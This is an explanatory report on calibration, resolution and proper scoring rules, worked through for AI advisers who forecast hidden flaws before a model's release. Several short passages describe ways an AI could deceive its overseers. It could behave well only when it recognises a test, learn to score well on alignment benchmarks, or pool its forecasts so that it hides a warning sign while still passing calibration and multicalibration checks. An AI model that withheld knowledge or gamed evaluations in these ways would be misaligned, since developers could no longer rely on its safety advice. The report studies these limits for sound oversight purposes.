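# Calibration versus informativeness in AI advice on safety decisions

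## Asking an AI whether a system is safe to release

AI developers test a new model before deciding whether to release it. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Others look for misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. No set of tests covers everything, so somebody has to judge how likely it is that a serious problem remains. People have mostly made this judgment, but developers have begun to ask AI systems for it too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews Anthropic's account of the misalignment risk.

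An AI might say there is a 4% chance that a model has a serious flaw its tests missed, or a 70% chance that an alignment method, a technique for making a model pursue the intended ends, will still work in a stronger model that nobody has built yet. These are probability forecasts, which attach a number between 0 and 100% to a claim that will turn out true or false. An AI might instead advise pausing training. That advice combines a probability with a judgment about how bad each possible mistake would be, which can hide the source of a disagreement. A developer and an AI may both put the chance of a flaw at 10% but disagree about the pause because they judge the severity of the mistakes differently. It is usually clearer to ask the AI for the probability and let the people responsible for the decision judge how bad each mistake would be.

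Some plans would have AIs make decisions as well as advise on them. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a strategy in which AIs do virtually all the work of aligning their successors and also make the strategic decisions. The strategy is based on the expectation that keeping humans in charge of those tasks will become uncompetitive and then infeasible. Deferring to an AI here means letting its judgment settle a decision in place of one's own.

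Anyone considering deferring to an AI needs to know what makes a stated probability worth acting on. A natural first test is calibration, meaning that events given probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. An adviser can be calibrated and still useless, most simply by always repeating the base rate.

### Base rates

The base rate is how often an event happens across a set of cases. If 100 of 1,000 release reviews involve a serious hidden flaw, the base rate is 10%. For someone who knows only that a model is up for review, the best estimate is 10%. A forecast becomes useful when it is higher than 10% for models that have such a flaw and lower for those that don't.

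Real developers have only a handful of earlier models to generalize from. Anthropic argues, among other things, that experience with its prior models suggests that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. This is a base-rate argument from a small sample, and small samples rule out little. If 5% of models had such a flaw, a run of 20 models would still be free of it about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and it would take a run of 59 to bring that chance below 5%. Even these figures assume that somebody would have noticed the flaw in the older models and that the new models resemble the old. Anthropic's list of limitations in its assessment includes the possibility that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

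### The decision threshold

Suppose that a pause costs 1 unit, whatever the pause turns up, and that it always brings a hidden flaw to light in time to fix it. Releasing a flawed model costs 20 units, and releasing a sound one costs nothing. Write p for the probability that the model has a flaw. The expected cost of releasing, the average over many such cases, is then

20 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 20p.

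The expected loss from pausing is 1, so pausing is better when 20p exceeds 1, which happens when p is above 5%. This probability is the decision threshold, the point at which the better action changes.

The threshold for pausing depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a pause causes a loss of C and a flawed release causes a loss of L, pausing is better when the probability of a flaw is above C/L. The threshold is 50% if a flawed release is twice as bad as a pause, and 1% if it is 100 times as bad. If the flaw could lead to catastrophe, a flawed release might be thousands of times as bad, and the developer would have to tell a probability of 0.005% from one of 0.05%. It is far from clear that any human or AI can do that for a new kind of system.

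The threshold also depends on how much a pause achieves. If the extra time uncovers an existing flaw only half the time, the developer who pauses pays 1 unit and still faces half of the original risk, for an expected cost of 1 + 10p. Comparing this with 20p moves the threshold to 10%. A developer with poor tools for finding flaws therefore has less reason to pause at any given level of worry, which is an uncomfortable result but a correct one on these assumptions. (It would change if the developer could choose a longer pause, or decline to release at all.)

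Pauses have real disadvantages, which developers sometimes accept. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay of the company's Mythos model among its commercially costly safety measures. Nobody has measured the losses from a pause on the same scale as the harm from a flawed release, and the figures of 1 and 20 serve only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

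If a developer pauses a release whenever the forecast probability is above 5%, a change in the forecast affects the decision only if it crosses that threshold, whatever its size. New evidence that moves the probability from 10% to 40% doesn't change the decision, because the developer would have paused anyway. Evidence that moves it from 6% to 4% leads the developer to release the system instead of pausing.

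### A thousand reviews and three advisers

In this example, several advisers assess 1,000 release reviews, 100 of which involve a serious hidden flaw. As before, a pause has a loss of 1 and a flawed release has a loss of 20. For each review, an adviser states the probability of a flaw before anyone knows whether there is one. We assume that the answer is later discovered in every case, including those where the developer paused. This rarely happens in practice, but it lets us compare the advisers on equal terms.

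The constant adviser states 10% every time because that is the base rate, and no other information affects its answer.

The sorting adviser can partly distinguish riskier models from safer ones. It gives a 2% probability of a flaw in 800 reviews and 42% in the remaining 200. Of the 800 models, 16 had a flaw, as did 84 of the 200, which accounts for all 100 flawed models. This adviser is good but imperfect. It assigns a low probability to 16 models that have a flaw, and more than half of the models it marks as risky are sound.

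The hedging adviser has the same evidence and sorts the reviews into the same two groups, but it states 8% for the group of 800 and 20% for the group of 200. Hedging means stating a probability nearer the base rate than one's evidence supports. An adviser might hedge out of caution, or because its training penalised confident mistakes.

| Adviser | Stated probability of a flaw | Number of reviews | Reviews with a flaw |
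|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sorting | 2% | 800 | 16 |
| Sorting | 42% | 200 | 84 |
| Hedging | 8% | 800 | 16 |
| Hedging | 20% | 200 | 84 |

A developer who receives one of these numbers for a single model cannot see the rest of the table. An answer of 10% might come from an adviser that studied the model closely and found the evidence balanced, or from one that would have given 10% for any model. The advisers' value, measured in losses avoided, depends on whether their numbers fall above or below 5%.

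### Low estimates that exclude little

Real safety judgments are harder to interpret than the numbers in the table, partly because they are often expressed in words. In its August report, which covers its models up to 15 July 2026, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". It had rated the risk "very low" in February, and it acknowledged in August that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. The argument for the rating is a chain of claims in similar language. One is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on the record of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of the models' training, and the alignment assessment of the models themselves. Taken alone, each of these supports nothing stronger than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

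Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they do not all fail together. A model that recognises when it is being tested, and behaves well for that reason, could undermine several of them at once, and Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes. The word "unlikely" is also ambiguous. One reader may take it to mean 4% and another 20%, and in the worked example they would make opposite decisions.

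METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published an outside review of this argument on 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

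The two halves of that verdict are consistent because METR's reviewers based the low estimate mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. The risk of catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, multiplied by the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it were. With invented numbers, a 20% chance of misalignment and a 1% chance of catastrophe given misalignment make an overall risk of 0.2%. When the second factor is small enough, the overall risk is low even if the first is almost unknown. But the estimate is then weak evidence about the next model. If a more capable system raised the second factor to 50%, the same 20% would mean a risk of 10%. An adviser that reported only the 0.2% would have been right about the current model but would have left out the 20% chance of misalignment, which its developer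 most needed to know before training a stronger one.

How much a clean test result should reassure anyone depends on what share of flaws the test would catch. This was already the main point of disagreement in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the worked example, suppose that all 1,000 models take a test that never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the 100 flaws. Then 950 models pass, 50 of them with a flaw, so the chance of a flaw in a model that has passed is 50/950, or 5.3%. That is below the base rate of 10% but still above the 5% threshold, so the developer should pause even after a clean result. If the test catches 90 of the 100 flaws, the chance drops to 10/910, or 1.1%, and release is the better choice. The developer sees the same clean result in both cases, and can't tell which side of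 the threshold the model is on without knowing how many flaws the test catches.

Access to more of a developer's data helps but has not removed the difficulty. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for a different risk, that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. For the August report, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But even though its reviewers had seen far more than the public, and the models already existed, METR found it only "plausible" that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

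Cotra argues that the problem is the state of the science more than any single report. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but an outsider can hardly tell whether a good score reflects a well-behaved model or one that learned in training to do well on the benchmark. An AI adviser that works from the same scores faces the same uncertainty, even if it gives an exact percentage.

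## Calibration and what it leaves out

A long record of forecasts can show that a forecaster's 10% is wrong, but a single outcome can't, because it could occur whether the model behind the forecast is sound or flawed. The statistician Philip Dawid described the usual check in 1982, in a passage that Foster and Vohra (2011) quote in their survey *Calibration*. From a long run of weather forecasts, one picks out the days on which the forecaster put the chance of rain close to some value, then finds the share of those days on which it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if the share matches the value for every value the forecaster uses.

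In symbols, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, write the condition as

E[y | p] = p,

which means that the average outcome among all the cases with forecast p is p itself. The constant adviser meets this condition, since it states 10% for 1,000 models and 100 of them have a flaw. So does the sorting adviser, because 16 out of 800 is 2% and 84 out of 200 is 42%. The hedging adviser fails in both of its groups. It states 8% where the frequency is 2%, and 20% where the frequency is 42%.

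Checking only the total would almost miss this failure. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration more broadly, so that forecasts are calibrated on a chosen set of cases if they add up to the number of events in that set. The hedging adviser's forecasts add up to 104 (800 × 0.08 + 200 × 0.20), against 100 actual flaws, because its overestimates for the safer models nearly offset its underestimates for the riskier ones. Höltgen also points out that people can learn from forecasts calibrated on a set how many of the events will occur, but not which ones. A developer with 1,000 models to review mostly needs to know which models are flawed.

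### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a forecaster is. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* divides the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the bin's midpoint. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published such diagrams for its own record. In June 2019 its 10% bin held 107,962 forecasts, and the events had happened 9% of the time, so the point fell just below the diagonal.

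The constant adviser's diagram has one point on the diagonal, and the sorting adviser's has two. The hedging adviser's has one point below the diagonal (8% stated, 2% observed) and one above it (20% stated, 42% observed). The line through these two points is steeper than the diagonal, which is typical of forecasts that stay too close to the base rate.

Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

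ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |f_b − p_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total, f_b is the observed frequency and p_b is the average forecast. The constant and sorting advisers both score zero. The hedging adviser scores 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.092, so its forecasts are off by 9.2 percentage points on average.

The measured calibration error depends on the bins, so a low figure means little unless the bins are reported too. With only two bins, split at 50%, all of the hedging adviser's forecasts would fall in the lower one, where the average forecast is 10.4% and the frequency is 10%, and its error would shrink to 0.4 points. Very narrow bins can inflate the error instead. If every forecast is slightly different, each bin holds one case and its frequency can only be 0 or 100%. Gopalan and colleagues note that, partly for this reason, no finite sample is enough to estimate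 expected calibration error in general.

### What a calibrated forecast guarantees

Someone who sees only a calibrated forecast can do no better than act on it as stated. Of the models with forecast p, a fraction p have a flaw, so the average loss from releasing them is 20p each, which is what the developer would have calculated from the forecast. Any rule that uses only the forecast must treat these models alike, and the developer's calculation already gives the action with the lowest average loss for the group. Gopalan and colleagues call the match between calculated and actual losses "no surprises" and the absence of a better rule "no regrets".

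The guarantee holds whatever the losses are, so people with different thresholds can use the same forecasts. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and hears the chance of rain. A timid traveller may unpack an umbrella at 20% and a hardy one only at 99%, but neither needs to learn the local forecaster's habits if the forecast is calibrated. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that, in the long run, forecasts are calibrated if and only if acting on them leaves no decision maker with regret, as long as the stakes are bounded.

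A developer who takes the hedging adviser's 8% at face value pauses, because 8% is above the 5% threshold. Pausing all 800 models rated 8% means a loss of 800 units, while releasing them would have meant a loss of 320 (16 flawed releases at 20 units each). A developer with access to the adviser's record could learn to read "8%" as 2%, but this private correction does harm if it continues after the adviser becomes calibrated. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose forecasting model was not calibrated, so the team placing the orders had learned to buy more than its forecasts indicated. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team dropped the habit.

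The guarantee covers only rules that use the forecast alone. With the constant adviser, which always gives the same forecast, the best such rule is to pause every time, and the developer could have worked that out from the base rate.

### Pooling

An adviser can discard information and remain calibrated. Suppose an adviser is calibrated on two groups, with n₁ cases at probability p₁ and n₂ cases at p₂. Then n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ events happen among the n₁ + n₂ cases. If the adviser instead gives every case the average probability, (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)/(n₁ + n₂), the forecasts are still calibrated because that average equals the observed frequency. The same argument covers any number of groups. Merging the sorting adviser's two groups gives (16 + 84)/1,000, or 10%, which is the constant adviser's forecast.

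The sorting adviser's record could also come from pooling. An adviser that knew exactly which 100 models were flawed could state a 2% chance of a flaw for each model in a group of 16 flawed and 784 sound ones, and a 42% chance for each in a group of the other 84 flawed models and 116 sound ones. Its record would be identical to that of an adviser that had honestly done its best. A calibration check therefore wouldn't reveal that the adviser had left out what it knew, whether through carelessness or by design.

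In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) split forecasting into two tasks, sorting cases into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. Calibration measures only the accuracy of the labels. In their example, it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is not calibrated, but anyone with the record of forecasts and outcomes can correct this by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. A constant 50% can't be corrected this way because it doesn't distinguish odd days from even days.

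The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, depends on both sorting and labelling. Lower scores are better. The perfect forecaster scores 0, the one who alternates between 75% and 25% scores 0.0625, and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that people should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

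A second adviser can sometimes recover information that the first one lost by pooling different cases under one probability. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) describes two calibrated weather forecasters whose reports overlap. Over 90 days, say, one gives a 1/3 chance of rain for the first 60 days and 2/3 for the last 30. The other gives 2/3 for the first 30 days and 1/3 for the last 60. Because both are calibrated, it rains on 20 of the first 60 days and also on 20 of the first 30, so the middle 30 days must be dry, even though neither forecaster ever gave a probability below 1/3. The example is unusually tidy. In general, as the paper stresses, several patterns of rain would fit the same reports, and a second adviser that pools the same cases as the first adds no information.

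### The conclave example

A forecaster who knows less can even get a better calibration score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on a point it credits to Eigil Rischel. A forecaster must state each cardinal's probability of becoming pope in a conclave of 100. Saying 1% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 will become pope. A more discerning forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95, and one of the front-runners wins. The success rate is then 20% among the cardinals given 10%, and zero among those given 0.5%. This forecaster has an expected calibration error of 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00975, or about one percentage point, while the forecaster who said 1% for everyone has an error of zero.

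The Brier scores come out the other way round:

| Forecaster | Sum of squared errors | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for all 100 cardinals | 0.99² + 99 × 0.01² = 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for 95 | 0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005² = 0.852 | 0.0085 | 0.00975 |

The example is slightly unfair to calibration because it uses only one conclave. Exactly one cardinal wins, so the constant forecast of 1% has to look perfect. The discerning forecaster has to look miscalibrated, because the frequency among the five front-runners can only be 20% or zero. If front-runners won half of a long series of such conclaves, the frequency would settle at 10% in the 10% bin and close to 0.5% in the other, and the apparent miscalibration would almost disappear.

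The Brier advantage also depends on luck in a single conclave. If an outsider had won, the discerning forecaster would have scored 0.0104, slightly worse than the constant forecast. Over many conclaves, the discerning forecaster scores better if the five front-runners include the winner more than about 28% of the time, whereas five names drawn at random would include him 5% of the time. A small difference in calibration error is therefore poor evidence about which adviser to consult when events are rare and records are short, as is likely with severe hidden flaws in AI systems.

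### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who updates its beliefs by the rules of probability must assign probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. Foster and Vohra use this theorem in their work on learning in games. The theorem gives nobody else a reason to trust the forecaster's calibration, because a forecaster with badly mistaken starting beliefs would be just as certain of its own.

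A later theorem guarantees actual calibration, even for a forecaster with no beliefs about the world. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an adversary who may choose the outcomes to make the forecaster look bad. The forecaster has to randomise. If it didn't, the adversary could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine otherwise, and every forecast would be at least 50 points away from the frequency that followed it. By randomising, the forecaster can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but not the result of the current random draw.

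In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart give a procedure for forecasting rain that is simple enough to run by hand. The forecaster chooses from a grid of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each probability, the forecaster tracks the excess, which is the number of rainy days that have followed that forecast minus the number it implied. If any probability has an excess of exactly zero, the forecaster states it. If none does, there must be two neighbouring probabilities where the lower has a positive excess and the upper a negative one, and the forecaster picks between them at random.

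Suppose the forecaster has said 40% on 10 days and it rained on 6 of them, 2 more than the forecast implied. The forecaster has also said 50% on 10 days and it rained on 4, 1 fewer than implied. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so the forecast with the larger error is less likely to be chosen. Rain would worsen the record at 40% and improve it at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the two effects almost cancel on average, whether or not it rains. The small remainder shrinks as the grid of possible forecasts becomes finer and the record longer.

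This forecaster never looks at the sky. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it only balances past errors. It would work equally well on a mix of unrelated questions about elections, football and hidden flaws in AI models. They add that the number of well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't surprise anyone, since calibration is so easy to achieve, though they don't suggest that real forecasters consciously do anything like this.

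The method is slow if an adversary chooses the outcomes. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) proves a version of the theorem in which N³ forecasts are enough to guarantee an average error of at most 1/N. A thousand reviews would therefore guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points, which is no better than the hedging adviser's 9.2, and guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take a million reviews. In the 1998 result, the total error over T forecasts grows no faster than T^(2/3). *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) improves this worst-case bound only slightly, lowering the exponent to about 0.663. Ordinary cases are much easier. When the base rate is stable, a forecaster who knows nothing else can state the frequency so far.

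A stricter test doesn't fully solve the problem. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. It applies to any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and would very probably pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass it just as reliably by randomising in the right way. The theorem also covers tests based on the Brier score, because a tester who doesn't know how predictable the events are can't say what score an expert should reach.

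Despite the theorem, an ignorant forecaster would need an impractical amount of computation to pass some tests. Other work covered in the survey shows that a test can compare two forecasters and identify the informed one when one of them knows the true probabilities. The Brier score is much better suited to ranking two advisers on the same cases than to certifying a single adviser.

### Calibration within subgroups

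A natural response to pooling is to require calibration on parts of the record as well as on the whole. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with weather that repeats the sequence dry, dry, wet, wet. A constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on the odd days and on the even days. But it is badly miscalibrated on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. A forecaster who had to be calibrated on those days as well would have to forecast close to 100% for them, which would reveal the pattern.

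Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed this idea out of a concern for fairness and called it multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A lender might give every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated for that community, but its creditworthy members can't get loans. Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be approximately calibrated within every group in a specified collection. The groups may be very numerous and may overlap.

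The collection can't include every possible group, because one such group would be exactly the people who will repay, and only a perfect forecaster could be calibrated on it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to reasonably large groups that a bounded computation can pick out from the available data. They also show that any set of forecasts can be made multicalibrated without becoming less accurate, as measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

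How informative multicalibration forces an adviser to be depends on the groups. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, observe that a constant forecast stays approximately multicalibrated even on a very large number of randomly chosen groups. In the worked example, a random half of the 1,000 reviews would contain about 50 flawed models, so a forecast of 10% would still be about right. But if the groups include the 200 models that the sorting adviser marks as risky, the constant adviser is no longer multicalibrated, because 42% of those models are flawed.

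They also work out exactly when multicalibration guarantees the best possible forecasts. The collection here is a set of simple prediction rules, which may be rescaled or shifted. An adviser is multicalibrated if, among the cases where it states the same probability, none of these rules has a lower squared error than the adviser's own number. This guarantees the best forecasts that the data allow if and only if, for every set of cases in which the true probability varies, at least one rule predicts better on that set than any constant would. The condition is easy for a single rule to meet, since the rule need only be slightly better than a constant, but hard for the collection, which must contain such a rule for every pattern that matters.

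Their algorithm takes all the cases with the same forecast, looks for a rule that predicts better on those cases, replaces the forecast with that rule's predictions, and repeats until no rule helps. Suppose a reviewer finds a check that picks out 100 of the sorting adviser's 800 safer models, and that 10 of those 100 have a flaw. The adviser would have to raise its forecast for the 100 from 2% to 10%. The remaining 700 include 6 flawed models, so it would have to lower their forecast to about 0.9%. The developer would then pause the 100 models, because their forecast would be above the 5% threshold.

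Multicalibration thus requires an adviser to use whatever the reviewers' own checks could have found, which is a much stronger requirement than calibration on the whole record. It doesn't require the adviser to use anything else. If an AI noticed a warning sign in some of those models that none of the checks could detect, it could keep stating 2% for all of them and still pass in every group.

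## Sharpness, resolution and discrimination

Three properties other than calibration help show how much an adviser knows. Sharpness is how close an adviser's probabilities are to 0 and 100%. Resolution is how far the frequency of flaws in each of the adviser's groups is from the base rate. Discrimination is how well the adviser ranks flawed models above sound ones. These properties are easy to confuse because a good adviser has all three, but a bad adviser can have one without the others.

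### Sharpness

For yes/no questions, a simple measure of sharpness is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. The value of p(1 − p) is 0 for a forecast of 0% or 100% and is highest, at 0.25, for a forecast of 50%, so a lower average means sharper forecasts. The constant adviser's average is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the sorting adviser's is 0.0644. The hedging adviser's is 0.0909, which makes it slightly less sharp than the constant adviser, even though it sorts the models exactly as well as the sorting adviser does.

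Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it is easy to measure and easy to fake. An adviser could flip a coin for each model and state a 0% or 100% probability of a flaw. Its forecasts would be as sharp as possible. But about 50 of the 500 models it gives 100% have a flaw, and so do about 50 of the 500 it gives 0%. Both frequencies equal the base rate, so the forecasts have no resolution.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They tested the idea on 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind energy site on the border of Oregon and Washington. Each forecast included a range that should contain the actual speed 90% of the time. Ranges built from the latest observed speed and its recent errors contained the actual speed 89.2% of the time and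 were 7.51 metres per second wide on average. A model that also used readings from two nearby weather towers had similar coverage, 88.4%, but its ranges averaged only 5.31 metres per second wide, so a grid operator would prefer them.

The principle began as a conjecture by Gneiting and colleagues that the sharpest calibrated forecasts would match the true probabilities. They didn't know how strict the definition of calibration had to be for this to hold, but their own examples showed that weak definitions were not enough. In a simulation, a forecaster who knew the current state of the weather and one who always gave the long-run distribution passed a standard calibration check equally well.

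### Proper scoring rules

Comparing advisers that differ in both calibration and sharpness requires a measure that covers both. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q minimizes their expected penalty by stating q, and strictly proper if any other answer has a higher expected penalty. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces this definition to work by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968.

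Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome. For a forecaster who believes q and states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

With q = 42%, this comes to 0.42 + 0.16p, which is lowest when p is 0. Under this rule the sorting adviser would score best by stating 0% for every model, including the 200 risky ones, and the developer would learn nothing of what the adviser knew.

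The Brier score squares the distance, which fixes the problem. The expected penalty becomes

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's answer affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. The second term reflects how unpredictable the forecaster believes the event to be.

The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper, and it ranks the three advisers in the same order as the Brier score does, with averages of 0.214 for the sorting adviser, 0.267 for the hedging adviser and 0.325 for the constant one. (Developers can also train AI forecasters on such scores, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five of them as training rewards.)

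The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0 and 100%. An adviser that states 0% for something that then happens gets a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared solar flare forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency with a set from Trinity College Dublin. The Korean forecasts had a slightly better Brier score, but their average logarithmic score was infinite, while Trinity's was finite. A single wrong forecast of 0 or 100% is enough to make that average infinite.

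The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable for a score to treat a mistaken 0% as unforgivable. His view seems right for forecasts of solar flares, but less obviously right for forecasts of catastrophes. An adviser that states 0% when the true frequency is 1% adds only 0.0001 to its Brier score. But if a flawed release were 1,000 times as bad as a pause, the developer should pause whenever the probability of a flaw exceeds about 0.1%, so the adviser's 0% would lead to the wrong decision every time. Each score is in effect an average over decision thresholds, and the logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%.

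### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

His own derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter one that compares three sets of forecasts for the same cases. One is the set the adviser issued. Another is the recalibrated set, which replaces each stated probability by the frequency observed when the adviser stated it. The last is the base rate, repeated for every case. Writing B for the Brier score of each set,

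B(issued) = [B(issued) − B(recalibrated)] − [B(base rate) − B(recalibrated)] + B(base rate).

This holds for any three numbers, since the added terms cancel, but the brackets measure useful quantities. The calibration error is how much the adviser's score would improve if somebody corrected its labels. Resolution is how much the corrected forecasts improve on the base rate, and uncertainty is the base rate's score.

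The formulas follow from the algebra used above for the Brier score. Take a group k that makes up a share w of all cases, with stated probability p and observed frequency f. The group's average Brier score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

Recalibration sets p equal to f and leaves f(1 − f), so it saves (p − f)². If the adviser had stated the base rate b for this group, the score would have been (b − f)² + f(1 − f), which is worse than the recalibrated score by (f − b)². Stating b for all cases treats them as one group with frequency b, for a score of b(1 − b). Averaging over the groups gives

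Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

In the worked example b is 10%, so uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for every adviser. The sorting adviser's resolution is

0.8 × (0.02 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.42 − 0.10)² = 0.00512 + 0.02048 = 0.0256.

The hedging adviser has the same groups and therefore the same resolution. Its calibration error is

0.8 × (0.08 − 0.02)² + 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.42)² = 0.00288 + 0.00968 = 0.01256.

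(This is smaller than its expected calibration error of 0.092 because it averages squared distances instead of plain ones.)

| Adviser | Average p(1 − p) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Sorting | 0.0644 | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0644 |
| Hedging | 0.0909 | 0.0126 | 0.0256 | 0.0770 |
| Coin-flipping | 0 | 0.4100 | 0 | 0.5000 |

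The hedging adviser scores better than the perfectly calibrated constant adviser because its resolution is about twice its calibration error. The coin-flipping adviser is the sharpest in the table and has by far the worst score.

The uncertainty term in the Brier score depends only on the cases, so scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. The forecaster who gave every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope knew nothing about any of them, yet scored 0.0099, far better than the sorting adviser. Likewise, an AI adviser's low Brier score on rare flaws is not evidence of skill by itself. Subtracting it from the score for always forecasting the base rate shows how much the adviser improved on that forecast.

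The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can remove calibration error but cannot add resolution. Correcting the hedging adviser's labels lowers its score to 0.0644, but no relabelling of the coin-flipping adviser's answers can lower its score below 0.09.

The terms vary between fields. Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", although a high value means that the forecasts are unreliable. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses "discrimination ability" for what this report calls resolution. There are also other ways to split the score than Murphy's. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) divides it according to whether forecasts and outcomes vary by the same amount, how strongly they correlate, and whether their averages agree.

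### Estimating the parts

An adviser's Brier score is easy to calculate from a record, but its parts are harder to estimate. If the constant adviser added random decimals to its 10%, so that all 1,000 of its forecasts differed slightly, each group would contain only one model. The formula would then give a resolution of 0.09, the highest possible, and a calibration error of about 0.09 that cancels it. The Brier score would stay at about 0.09, and the forecasts would be no more informative than before.

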